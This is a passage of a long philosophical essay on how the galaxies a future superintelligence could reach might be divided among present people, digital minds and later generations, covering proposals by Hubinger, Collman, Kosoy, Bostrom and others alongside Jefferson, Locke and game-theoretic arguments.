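Digital minds could have large claims even under rules that aren't based on maximising wellbeing. Suppose a fund could pay 8 billion people $50,000 a year each. If 8 trillion digital minds had an equal right to the payment, everyone would get about $50. A digital mind might live well on that, but a human would starve. Dividing the fund to give everyone the same benefit instead of the same cash would not help humans either, because, as Shulman and Bostrom put it, the fund would pay for a year of a digital mind's life before a day of a human's. If digital minds had equal votes, they would also control taxes and property law.

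To prevent this, people would have to favour humans over digital minds with the same moral status, or limit how fast those minds could reproduce. Either could look like the discrimination that people once used to justify oppressing one another. Shulman and Bostrom suggest testing such rules by asking what people would do if humans had the same abilities. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes from garden waste, governments would probably set quotas, or require parents to put up enough money to support each child. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share one vote with their copies.

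Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would consider this split 99.99 per cent as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think that ordinary people might consider it at least 90 per cent as good as keeping everything for themselves, because digital minds would make the world so rich. If there were 2 × 10²¹ stars to divide, each of 8 billion people would still get 25 million.

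That second figure depends on people getting sharply diminishing returns from extra resources. Someone who wanted to live as long as her resources allowed would give up 99.99 per cent of her life for nothing. The compromise is attractive if such people are rare.

The arrangement would also have to last. Digital minds would vastly outnumber humans and could think faster, and they might later decide that 0.01 per cent was too much. Shulman and Bostrom suggest making sure that most digital minds have good lives and want to uphold the arrangement, including when they design their successors. They recognise that there may be something wrong with designing people to consent. Parents routinely teach children to respect existing institutions, but many people would object if parents engineered this attitude into their children's genes. Shulman and Bostrom still think the arrangement could be defensible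 as a practical compromise, particularly if the digital minds endorsed it. They compare it with society's support for minorities who are expensive to look after, which is commonly considered permissible.

### Why present people might resist

Hubinger had two objections of his own to the best-use rule. First, it doesn't reward people for what they do now. An engineer who gave up a fortune to make AI safe would get no more than one who took the fortune and cut corners on safety. Second, present people might not agree to it. If their agreement were needed, they could demand equal shares instead, whereas the best-use rule would guarantee them nothing.

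Hubinger thought that the rule at least created no bad incentives. Joe Collman, another LessWrong user, disagreed, reasoning that he was not the best possible use of the matter he was made of. The AI might be able to change him gradually into something better without interrupting his consciousness, but that would probably take more resources than recycling him. People who expected to be recycled would have a strong incentive to stop the AI from ever following the rule. If they couldn't, the selfish response would be to enjoy life while it lasted and stop caring about what came afterwards.

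Sparing present people would use almost none of the available energy. Giving 8 billion people a million watts each would take about one part in 50 billion of the Sun's output, and the Sun is one of perhaps 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars. But a strict maximiser would have no reason to give them even this energy if digital minds could use it better. Collman's objection is therefore strong against an AI that maximises total wellbeing with no exceptions. It is much weaker against extrapolated volition, since few people would want the AI to recycle them, however long they thought about it. A guaranteed minimum for present people would also answer most of the objection, but it would give them special weight, which the rule forbids.

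### Payment for good already done

The past-contribution rule is a response to Hubinger's complaint that the best-use rule rewards nobody. It extends the idea of impact certificates, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano described in 2014. A person who does something good issues a certificate that represents the credit for it. She can sell the certificate to someone who wants to pay for good results, and the buyer then holds the credit in her place. Buyers can resell certificates, so an investor can fund a promising project early and profit if it succeeds.

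Suppose a foundation would pay $1 million for the certificate of a new vaccine, and a research team has a 10 per cent chance of developing one. An investor who wanted only to break even on average could pay the team $100,000 now for the certificate. The team gets money when it needs it, the investor takes the risk, and the foundation pays only if the vaccine is developed.

Retroactive funding also pays for work after its results are known, with or without certificates. The software project Optimism and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, popularised the term in 2021. They reasoned that it is easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be useful.

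In Hubinger's version, the final buyer is a superintelligence and the reward is galaxies. The superintelligence could judge past actions far better than any foundation, and the reward would be larger than anything a person could earn today. He thought this rule gave present people the best incentives of the four, provided they expected the reward.

His main objection was that people who did the most good in the past might not go on doing good. A brilliant engineer who prevented a catastrophe might want a thousand galaxies for something pointless or cruel. He therefore preferred to mix this rule with the best-use rule. One reader of his post suggested combining them by treating best use as an altruist's ultimate goal and rewards as a means to it. The AI would then set aside only as much for rewards as was needed to motivate people. If 1 per cent of the endowment were enough, the reward fund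 would contain 200 million galaxies and the other 99 per cent would go to the best use.

### Collman's example

Collman argued that the past-contribution rule might create terrible incentives. He imagined a person who could either try to save the world herself or leave it to someone more likely to succeed.

| Choice | Chance that everyone dies | Chance of rescue | Who gets the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
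| Act yourself | 90% | 10% | You |
| Leave it to someone else | 85% | 15% | Someone else |

Everyone is better off if the would-be rescuer leaves the task to someone else, because acting herself cuts the chance of survival by a third. But she has an incentive to act anyway, since the reward goes to the rescuer and nobody will be left to penalise her if she fails.

Suppose she cares only about her own share and has linear returns. An ordinary survivor gets one share and the rescuer gets *k* shares. If she acts, she can expect 0.10 × *k*. If she steps aside, she can expect 0.15 × 1. She therefore acts whenever

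0.10 × *k* > 0.15, which means *k* > 1.5

A reward of a thousand shares would be far more than enough to tempt her. Someone with sharply diminishing returns would be harder to tempt, because she would care little about the extra galaxies and a lot about the lower chance of survival. Collman expected the gamble to appeal most to people who were selfish, reckless and hungry for power, and whose wishes for the future were furthest from everyone else's.

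The same weakness affects any reward that can't fall below zero. Suppose a risky plan is equally likely to do 100 units of good or 100 units of harm, and a safe plan does 10 units of good. On average, the risky plan does no net good. But if people are paid for good results and never charged for bad ones, the risky plan has an average reward of 50 and the safe plan a reward of 10. Ordinary impact certificates also have this problem, since the worst outcome for an investor is a worthless certificate.

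### Attempts to repair the reward

Collman suggested rewarding people for the expected value of their actions when they took them, whatever happened afterwards. In his example, the person who acted herself instead of stepping aside would get no reward even if she succeeded, because her choice lowered the chance of survival by 5 percentage points. Someone who stepped aside would get credit for raising it by the same amount.

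For this to work, the AI would need to reconstruct the odds as they stood at the time. Collman wanted it to use the estimate that each person's information and valid reasoning justified. Using people's own estimates would reward overconfidence. A superintelligence might be able to work out the justified estimate from records, but people could also choose what to find out. A company head who avoided a safety test would have no bad results to take into account, so the AI would also have to judge the decision to avoid the test. People today would have to guess how the AI would judge all this, and the reward would be a poor incentive if they couldn't predict who would get it.

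Collman also thought that ideal incentives would require punishment as well as reward. Otherwise people would aim for the largest possible effect without worrying enough about whether it was good or bad. If incentives were all that mattered, he could see no way to avoid some chance of a "hell" for people who had been reckless with AI. He considered this a drawback of perfect incentives and went on to look for a kinder approach.

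Tamsin Leake, another participant in the discussion, thought nobody should ever try to make things as bad as possible by another person's standards. She suggested that everyone start with one full share and lose part of it for endangering the world. A person whose actions destroyed two-thirds of timelines (the different ways history might branch) would keep a third of a share. The share could approach zero but never become negative, so the AI would have no reason to torment anyone. Leake said she wasn't committed to this scheme.

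Collman replied that the proposal wouldn't motivate anyone to save the world, because a rescuer would get the same full share as someone who did nothing. The AI could count failing to save the world as destroying it, but then almost everyone would get practically nothing.

He also doubted that it would deter gamblers. Suppose someone plans to switch on a new AI and thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it will kill everyone. She is usually uncertain about whether the design is safe, and the answer will be nearly the same in every timeline, like the answer to a hard sum she hasn't worked out. So there is an 80 per cent chance that nearly all timelines end in disaster and a 20 per cent chance that about 99 per cent of them go well, rather than a certainty that a fifth of them go well.

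Suppose someone launches an AI whose design she knows has only a 0.2 chance of being safe. If she survives, the design was almost certainly safe, so Leake's scheme lets her keep about 0.99 of a share, instead of the 0.2 that would reflect the risk she knowingly took. Before the gamble, her expected share is therefore about 0.2 × 0.99, or 0.198, instead of the intended 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. The penalty almost disappears, since she would expect 0.2 without it. To restore it, the AI would have to judge her by what she knew at the time, which brings back the difficulties of rewarding expected value.

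Another fix is to cap the reward at a fairly low level. Collman suggested that a person who saved the world might get about the same share as anyone else in the most helpful 1 per cent of people. Someone who already expected to be in that group would then step aside for a person more likely to succeed, since doing so would raise their own chance of the maximum share, for example from 10 to 15 per cent. Overconfident people would also have less to gain from grand schemes.

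A capped reward would still tempt selfish people who didn't expect to qualify otherwise. In Collman's example, the cap would have to be below 1.5 ordinary shares to deter them, or below about 1.07 if the chances of rescue were 14 and 15 per cent. A cap low enough to remove the temptation in every case would amount to equal shares. It would also give nobody a selfish reason to make a great sacrifice, because a person who risked her life would get no more than others who had helped but sacrificed little. Collman wondered whether this might still be the best option available. It probably is if the main danger is reckless people competing to be the rescuer, but this is less clear if too few people are trying.

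### A tenth for altruists

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* reserves a tenth of the claims on space for altruists, which is a limited version of the past-contribution rule. That tenth would be about 2 billion galaxies. If 1 per cent of present people qualified and everyone shared the rest equally, each altruist would get 25 galaxies on top of the 2.25 that everyone received, for a total of about twelve times an ordinary share. Even if the AI picked entirely the wrong people, the other nine-tenths of the endowment would be unaffected.

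Rewarding altruistic behaviour might avoid some problems with rewarding results. A person who stepped aside for a more capable rescuer could qualify, and so could someone whose careful efforts failed. Altruists might also use their galaxies better than people who had only been effective, which would partly address Hubinger's worry about what past contributors do next.

A critic of the scenario on LessWrong objected that people would game the test. The objection draws on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. If the judges counted donations, for example, people would give to whatever was most visible, whether or not it helped. The critic also thought that people who feared permanent inequality would accumulate wealth rather than be good in the hope of a reward, and considered the reward one of the least likely parts of the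 scenario.

Gaming would matter less if the judges could recognise real benefits, because funding safety research can help others even if the funder only wants to win a galaxy. But *AI 2040* reserves the share for altruists, and a superintelligence might be able to tell who had acted from concern for others and who had acted for the prize. Rewarding only the altruists would give selfish people no reason to change what they do, while rewarding both groups would give galaxies to people who might then stop helping others.

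## Moral arguments for and against present people keeping everything

Kosoy would divide the endowment equally among present people and let each owner decide how much to give to those who come later. Her reply to Hubinger defends this in a few sentences. In steps, the argument is:

1. A rational agent maximises its own utility function.
2. Present people will hold the resources.
3. Utilitarianism gives someone who isn't a utilitarian no reason to act otherwise.
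4. So present people who aren't utilitarians will, if they are rational, use the resources for whatever they value.

Kosoy points out that a rational agent maximises its own utility function by definition, but a definition can't establish who is entitled to what. A rational burglar also maximises his utility function, and so would Hubinger if he controlled the AI, told it to follow the best-use rule and left Kosoy with nothing.

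Whether present people will hold the resources depends on the rule for dividing them, which is itself in dispute. Under the best-use rule, the AI holds everything. Present people will certainly make the first decision, but that doesn't by itself make the resources theirs, since trustees also make decisions about money that belongs to someone else.

Kosoy's claim about utilitarianism depends on what counts as a reason. Some philosophers, following David Hume, think people have a reason to do something only if it serves something they care about. If they are right, so is Kosoy. Others think that a man who doesn't care about repaying a loan still has a reason to repay it. Even if utilitarianism gives Kosoy no reason to share, another moral theory might. A person can reject the idea that the right act maximises total wellbeing and still believe that later people have rights.

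The argument also proves too much. The head of an AI company could use it against Kosoy herself: he will hold the resources, he wants to keep them, and a belief in equality gives him no reason to share unless he already has that belief. To answer him, Kosoy needs a claim about entitlement. She seems to assume one when she tells utilitarians to pay from their own share, since a share is someone's own only if that person has a right to it. With this claim added, the argument is much stronger:

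1. People may use what they are entitled to in any way that wrongs nobody.
2. Nobody made the galaxies or owns them, so everyone alive at the division is entitled to an equal part.
3. People who don't exist have no claim, and leaving them uncreated wrongs nobody.
4. So present people may keep everything, and anyone who wants more for later people should give it from their own share.

This version doesn't rely on a definition of rationality, and it gives the company head no right to take everything. But its defenders have to explain why a person born the day after the division gets nothing, when the people who received galaxies didn't make them either. They have to hold that being alive at the time of the division makes a moral difference. The economist Stephen Marglin took a similar position on public investment in 1963, holding that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences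 of its present citizens.

### People who don't exist yet

On a person-affecting view of morality, an act can be bad only if it is bad for someone. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the idea in 1973 by saying that morality is in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people. If a couple decide not to have a child, no child suffers from the decision. In the same way, an owner who leaves a galaxy empty deprives nobody, however many happy people could have lived there.

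An owner would still face moral limits. Most people who hold person-affecting views think it is wrong to create someone whose life would be nothing but suffering, because that person would exist and could complain. An owner would therefore be allowed to leave a galaxy empty but not to fill it with tormented digital minds. Defenders of these views have found it hard to explain why a possible person's misery counts against creating her when her happiness doesn't count in favour.

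Derek Parfit's non-identity problem, which he set out at length in 1984, seems to strengthen present people's case. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, explains in a footnote that different actions lead different sperm to fertilise different eggs, so different people are born. Suppose present people can either reserve half the galaxies for later or keep them all. Their choice will affect who meets whom and when they have children, and after a few generations the two plans would produce entirely different populations. A woman born poor because present people kept everything would never have existed if they had reserved half. If her life is worth living, she can't say that their choice made her worse off.

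Parfit imagined a community that uses up its resources and lives better for a couple of centuries, after which the quality of life is much lower than it would have been under a more careful policy. No particular descendant is worse off, since the careful policy would have led to different people being born. Parfit still thought there was a moral reason against using up the resources, so he held that morality can't only be about harm to particular people. Someone who defends present people keeping everything has to accept that the community did nothing wrong, or explain why using up the galaxies is different.

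The non-identity problem also does not apply to everyone born after the division. Bostrom makes an exception for embryos, because present actions can affect their future lives. A child conceived before the division and born a week after it would be the same person whether or not she got a share, so excluding her would make her worse off.

Something similar is true of later people once they exist. A decision made in 2040 might determine who is alive in 2140. But if an AI guard turns a woman away from an unused star in 2140, it makes a particular person worse off than if it had let her in. Even if she owes her existence to the original division, the owner still has to claim a right to keep her out, so the argument returns to entitlement.

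### The value of the lives that could exist

Bostrom's main argument in 2003 concerned how much good is at stake. He considered the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and makes up only a small part of the cosmic endowment. He assumed that it has 10¹³ stars, that each could power computers running 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human brain needs at most 10¹⁷:

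10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once

If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Bostrom also estimated the loss without digital minds. If 10 billion human beings lived around each star, it would still be more than 10 trillion lives a second.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, even though the argument appears to favor haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny fraction of the total, while extinction wastes all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

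The same reasoning applies to waste by owners. If present people left a tenth of the stars idle for ever, a utilitarian would consider this about as bad as a 10 per cent chance of losing everything. Bostrom pointed out that many non-utilitarians, such as people who value friendship, beauty or noble character, should also agree that idle stars are an enormous loss. The conclusion holds as long as they don't value a good life less because many others exist or because it comes late.

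Kosoy can accept every number in this calculation and still argue that she may keep her share. Bostrom estimated how much good the stars could do, but people aren't always obliged to do the most good with what is theirs. Most people think a man may keep his second kidney even if donating it would save a stranger. Keeping the kidney is harder to justify than keeping a galaxy in one respect, because the stranger already exists and will die without it, but easier in another, because the kidney is part of his body, whereas the galaxy's owner has never seen it.

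Bostrom also considered what follows if only existing people matter. If none of them would live long enough to use the stars, extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years from each of 6 billion lives. That is a terrible loss, but he thought it comparable to poverty and disease. If there was even a 1 per cent chance that some of them would live to use the stars, the expected benefit could be astronomical.

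How much present people would lose by sharing depends on whether their returns from extra resources diminish. Bostrom observed that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than people with far less money, but he thought that future technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, with no obvious point at which more resources would stop helping. If returns do diminish, present people could give away almost all the galaxies and be almost as well off, so they would have little reason to keep everything even if they had a right to.

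### A worked case that counts only existing people

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, calculates what existing people should want if later people don't count. He assumes that they would live for another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If AI cured ageing, and everyone faced only the low risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect another 1,400 years. Suppose superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once. Launching it now increases life expectancy if

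(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97%

Much of this depends on the figure of 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 instead of 40, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. Bostrom's claim is about average life expectancy, and he adds that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately.

He then lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. Each year of waiting costs lives, since about one person in 40 dies, but it also reduces the risk. Let *m₀* be the yearly death rate before superintelligence, *m₁* the rate afterwards and *r* the rate at which the risk falls. In Bostrom's simplest model with waiting, existing people do best to launch once the risk has fallen to

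(*m₀* − *m₁*) / (*m₀* + *r*)

If the risk falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105. The formula then gives (0.025 − 0.0007) / (0.025 + 0.105), so existing people would accept about a 19 per cent chance of extinction.

A utilitarian who wanted to fill the endowment with happy lives would wait far longer. By Ord's estimate, a year's delay loses only one part in 5 billion of the reachable galaxies. If the risk kept falling by a tenth each year and nothing else threatened humanity, the best waiting times would be:

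| Risk of extinction if launched today | Best wait, counting only existing people | Best wait, counting everyone the endowment could hold |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 175 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 184 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 188 years |

Almost everyone alive today would die before the utilitarian's launch. The figures for utilitarians are oversimplified, because safety research would not progress at the same rate for two centuries and other disasters could happen. But the gap is so large that modest corrections wouldn't close it.

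Bostrom's more elaborate models include people who care less about the distant future and people who gain less from each extra year of life. Both assumptions usually lengthen the wait, though seldom by much. Binder's earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), also found that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should.

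Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. In a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he wouldn't call the person-affecting view correct, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. Anyone who thinks it would be monstrous to gamble with all later generations, even if the gamble lengthened present lives on average, already gives later people some weight.

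Bostrom's calculation offers little support for keeping the galaxies, because it is about medicine and long life on Earth. Present people would need only a tiny part of the Sun's output for that, so they would keep nearly all the benefits he counts even if later people received every other star.

### Jefferson and the rights of the living

Existing people could also claim the endowment by right, whatever its best use. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson asked whether one generation may bind another, and answered that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living" and that the dead have no rights over it. A usufruct is a right to use something and take what it produces without using it up, as a tenant might pick the apples but not cut down the trees.

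Part of the letter supports Kosoy's side. Jefferson wrote that the living may manage the earth and its produce as they please while their usufruct lasts. They don't need their ancestors' permission, and he gives unborn people no vote. Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, notes that the basic idea was already commonplace when Jefferson wrote, since natural-law writers had long described the earth as a common stock for people to live on.

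But Jefferson used the principle mainly to limit what the living could do. He imagined that the last two kings of France had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled all the income from French land. He thought the French would not have to leave their country to the bankers, because they had the same right to the soil as their predecessors, and that right came from nature rather than inheritance. Monticello's *Generational Debt* takes this to mean that people may claim no more of the earth than a fair amount for one lifetime.

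Jefferson calculated how long a generation's decisions could bind later ones. From a French table of deaths, he worked out that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every debt, law and constitution should expire after that. He held that perpetual monopolies and hereditary privileges were no more valid, even if someone had paid for them, because the seller had no right to sell them. By this reasoning, no one could hold a permanent title to a galaxy.

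If people had Bostrom's life expectancy of 1,400 years and a constant risk of death, half the present adults would still be alive after 970 years, so Jefferson's 19-year limit would become 970 years. If nobody died, the limit would never arrive. But the limit could instead be reached when the original adults become a minority of living adults. In Jefferson's example the population was stable, so this happened when half of them had died. In a growing population of very long-lived people, it would happen long before then. If Jefferson's point was that the living majority should rule, present people would lose their authority once people born later outnumbered them.

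In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in 1790 that nature gives the living a title only to the earth in its natural state, and that they owe something in return if they benefit from improvements the dead made. He thought a debt could fairly pass to later generations if it had paid for something that benefited them, such as defence against a conqueror, and didn't exceed the benefit. He also warned that if all property laws expired every 19 years, people would fight over them, and property would lose value as each deadline approached.

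An unsettled galaxy is in its natural state, so on Madison's principle present people have earned nothing from it yet. They could still ask for something in return for whatever they do to make it habitable. A positive singularity might be the most valuable thing anyone ever does for posterity, and the people responsible could ask for a great deal without exceeding the benefit. But only a few present people will have helped bring it about, so Madison's principle favours something like the past-contribution rule over equal shares.

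### Locke's condition

The English philosopher John Locke argued in 1689 that a person who works on unowned land makes it his own, provided that he leaves "enough, and as good" for others. He compared this to drinking from a river, which does not injure the next person because they still have the whole river.

Present people would have trouble meeting these conditions. They have done no work on distant galaxies, and Locke didn't think people could acquire land just by listing it in a register. If they divided the whole endowment, they would leave nothing unowned, and no new galaxies will become reachable to replace what they took. The proposal to divide only the stars within 1,000 light years comes much closer to meeting Locke's condition that enough be left for others, because almost all of the endowment would remain unowned.

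Robert Nozick interpreted the condition more generously in 1974. He thought people could take even the last piece of land if this left nobody worse off than if everything had remained unowned. This might let present people keep the galaxies. Undeveloped stars are useless without advanced technology, and later people who owned none might still enjoy medicine, power and comfort that no one could have had in an unowned world.

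Nozick's interpretation would also permit enormous inequality. An owner could keep 250 billion stars and satisfy the condition by giving a later person a pleasant apartment. Whether this is fair depends on the comparison, because the apartment is much better than life in a wilderness but much worse than an equal share. Nozick compares it with the wilderness, which favours whoever gets there first. He would need an independent reason for that choice, because people who come later have good reason to compare it with an equal share instead.

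### Oligarchs who never die

People who don't exist yet can't vote, bargain or retaliate. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner calls the result the "tyranny of the contemporary". His main example is climate change, in which each generation enjoys cheap energy and leaves the harm to the next. That generation is then tempted to do the same, so the damage accumulates.

Gardiner's problem differs from Hubinger's in two ways. Burning coal makes the world worse for later people, whereas keeping a galaxy may only withhold a benefit, and many people think harming is worse than failing to help. On the other hand, each generation in Gardiner's example eventually gets its own turn to make decisions, but nobody else gets a turn if present people own everything and never die.

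Eight billion owners could still be an oligarchy, because far more people could live on their property. At Arbital's lower estimate of 10²⁵ minds for each star, one owner's 250 billion stars could hold 2.5 × 10³⁶ people, all living under conditions that the owner set. Some owners would be generous, but a tenant whose kind landlord can evict him at any moment is still less free than one with a secure lease. Some political philosophers think such dependence is wrong even if the landlord never uses his power. This objection doesn't rely on adding up wellbeing, so Kosoy's rejection of utilitarianism doesn't answer it.

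Ordinary fortunes also give some people power over others, but not forever. The founder dies, the heirs divide the money or waste it, and later governments can tax what is left. Power over beliefs fades too. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten suppressed the worship of every god but Aten and built monuments meant to last. After his death, the old religion gradually returned and people demolished many of his monuments.

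*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make rules last far longer. It defines AGI as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. People could write their rules into such a system, keep copies in many places, and use error correction to prevent even small changes. If an AI enforcing the rules seemed to drift from its original goals, an untouched copy could check its decisions. With the support of most of the world's economic and military powers, an institution built this way could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

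The three researchers claim that this would be feasible, not that it is likely. They are more confident that the stored information would survive than that nobody could find a way for an AI's values to drift. They also name alien civilisations as the thing most likely to disrupt an otherwise permanent arrangement.

Ending ageing would remove one historical source of change, though its importance is uncertain. Finnveden et al. cite Bryan Caplan's view that the replacement of dead leaders was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. They also cite Anders Sandberg's finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, presumably because so many lose power in other ways. AI enforcement could matter more than long life, since it could prevent the coups, invasions and revolts that end most regimes.

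Space could make the first division especially durable. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* considers the possibility that a star's defenders could always defeat an attacker, which would let the first owners keep their stars indefinitely. They might sell some or give some away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first. Owners could also alter their own minds so that their preferences would never change, and design new people to approve of the arrangement. A later person might then be unable to outlive, overthrow or persuade an owner.

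Lock-in could benefit later people. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that it might be good to make basic human rights permanent, or to create institutions that only democratic votes or moral reflection could change. AI guards could just as easily enforce a rule that every new person receives a share. Kosoy's side can also reply that the best-use rule concentrates power far more, because one AI acts on one theory of value, while 8 billion owners would at least make different mistakes. This is a good reason to prefer many owners to one, but not a reason to draw them all from the first generation.

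### Whether to create people, and what to give them

Hubinger's claim that equal shares would be a moral catastrophe combines two complaints, and someone can consistently care about only one of them. The first is that present people might create too few later people or the wrong kind of lives. The second is that they might dominate the people they do create. The number of lives in *Astronomical Waste* bears on whether to create people. Locke's condition, the worry about oligarchs, and the argument that nobody would choose such rules behind a veil of ignorance all bear on how to treat people who will exist in any case.

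| Position | Must owners create more people? | What do they owe the people they create? |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Yes, if this produces the most wellbeing | Whatever produces the most wellbeing |
| Present people may keep everything | No | A life worth living |
| Creators must endow | No | A share of resources, with secure ownership |

The last position is a compromise in which nobody has to fill a galaxy with people, but anyone who creates a person must give that person a fair start. Most societies already treat parents this way, since a couple may remain childless but must support any children they have. The philosopher Eric Rakowski defended a version in 1991, arguing that people who choose to have children should provide the children's fair shares themselves and not reduce everyone else's.

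This would avoid the incentive to multiply that Hubinger saw in equal shares. Someone who made a million copies of a digital mind would have to divide his own galaxies among them, so his neighbours would lose nothing. The position also has an answer to the non-identity problem. In 1982 Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who accept money to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child has a life worth living and would not exist without the deal, but almost everyone thinks the couple wrong the child. If that is right, people can have rights against their creators even when their creators have not made them worse off.

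The resources needed depend on what counts as a fair start. If it meant a million watts for life, an owner with 250 billion stars could provide for about 10³² people. If it meant an equal part of the creator's wealth, shares would shrink quickly. In a family that doubled every generation and divided its stars equally each time, everyone would have less than one star after 38 generations. That would still be vast wealth by present standards, though far less than a childless neighbour would have kept.

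The rule still has several problems. Someone who had sold her share would have nothing to give a child, so the rule would in effect forbid the poor to have children unless everyone else contributed. An owner might design minds that were content with very little and claim that a tiny share was fair to them. He might do this in a galaxy too remote for anyone else to check, so the AI guards would need the power to inspect private property. A utilitarian would also object that an owner who created nobody would owe nothing, so the rule would allow the stars to stay empty forever.

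A person with a secure share could still lack political power. If present people alone wrote the rules that the guards enforced, a later person might own a star but have no say over what she could build there or whom she could invite. An endowment would protect her from an individual owner, but she would also need a vote to protect her from all the owners acting together.

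## Whether asking others to fund utilitarian aims is a defection

Giving later people shares and votes would leave present people with less. Kosoy calls it defection when utilitarians demand part of her share for this purpose.

The police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves one year. If only one testifies, that one goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two. Testifying is the defection, and it shortens a suspect's sentence by a year whatever the other does. Two selfish suspects therefore both testify and serve two years each, though each would have served only one if both had stayed silent.

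### Kosoy's charge as a game

Suppose Kosoy and a utilitarian are the only present people, and each holds half of the galaxies. Either can use 0.1 of the total to contest the other's half, for example by lobbying or by seeking control of the AI that enforces the division. A player who contests alone wins everything and ends up with 0.9. If both contest, their efforts cancel out and each ends up with 0.4.

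| | The utilitarian leaves Kosoy's half alone | The utilitarian contests it |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy leaves the utilitarian's half alone | Kosoy 0.5, utilitarian 0.5 | Kosoy 0, utilitarian 0.9 |
| Kosoy contests it | Kosoy 0.9, utilitarian 0 | Kosoy 0.4, utilitarian 0.4 |

Contesting raises a player's share from 0.5 to 0.9 if the other holds back, and from 0 to 0.4 if the other contests. Each player therefore has a reason to contest whatever the other does, but if both contest, each gets 0.4 instead of 0.5. Contesting is therefore a defection in this game, as Kosoy claimed. This is true even though the utilitarian would spend the galaxies on other people, because the figures measure how much each player can devote to their own aims, and conflict over generous aims can waste as much as conflict over selfish ones.

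The result holds if contesting lowers a player's payoff by any amount between zero and 0.5. If it didn't lower the payoff at all, two contests would cancel out and nobody would lose. If it lowered the payoff by more than 0.5, nobody would contest. So a utilitarian who asks Kosoy for part of her share is not defecting, because asking barely lowers anyone's payoff and she can refuse. Kosoy objected to a demand, and her charge of defection fits the best-use rule better than it fits a request, because under that rule the AI would take her share whether or not she agreed.

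Kosoy added that such a demand would give people like her an incentive to defect back. Threats of this kind work best when the players will meet again. If they played this game repeatedly, a player who contested once would gain 0.4, then lose 0.1 in every later round in which both contested, so four such rounds would cancel the gain. Present people may divide the galaxies only once, so Kosoy's suggested agreement not to compete would probably need somebody to enforce it. A penalty above 0.4 would make contesting a bad choice whatever the other player did.

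### The starting point

Each player starts this game with half by assumption. If the head of an AI company started with everything, Kosoy would be the one contesting the split by claiming an equal share. Her charge of defection therefore assumes that equal shares among present people are the fair starting point.

Suppose instead that the fair starting point is a third each for Kosoy, the utilitarian and later people. If the two present people take half each, they defect by taking the later people's third. A utilitarian who then asks Kosoy for a sixth of the total is asking her to give back her half of that third.

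A third is an arbitrary figure, however. Nobody can work out later people's fair share without knowing how many of them there will be, and that number depends on how resources are divided. Equal shares among present people at least require only a definite list of claimants, though that list may still be unfair.

Taking from later people also only partly fits the game theorist's definition of defection. Defection leaves everyone worse off if everyone does it, much as successive generations in Gardiner's climate example suffer from their predecessors' emissions. But the generation that divides the galaxies has already received its inheritance, and nobody can take it back, so it can defect against later people without suffering from defection itself.

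### People who cannot retaliate

A contemporary who loses her share can sue, strike or fight, but someone born centuries later usually can't do anything to the people who left her with nothing, because they are dead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice*, this permanent imbalance of power is one of the main ways relations between generations differ from relations between contemporaries, whose relative power can change. If justice consisted only of returning benefits and keeping bargains, later people would have no claim on the galaxies.

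Very long lives might not improve later people's position. If present people lived for another 1,400 years, many later people would be their contemporaries and could trade, argue and make demands. But a later person whose labour was worthless would have little to trade, and AI guards could stop her from retaliating, so she would be as powerless as someone born after the owners had died.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone so powerless can have rights. On the will theory, a person with a right must be able to demand or waive what others owe her, so people who will never overlap with us can't have rights against us. On the interest theory, a right protects an interest whether or not its holder can exercise the right, so a baby can have rights. A later person who lived alongside the owners could at least state her demand, so she might have rights on either theory.

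Gentile and Sacconi (2026), in *Justice Across Generations*, review several attempts to explain what present people owe to those they will never meet. Joseph Heath proposes indirect reciprocity, a chain of cooperation that links each generation to the next. A pension scheme is similar, because workers support the retired and expect later workers to support them. Such a chain gives people a selfish reason to treat the young well only while they expect to need them, so it would give no such reason to owners who have machines to look after them.

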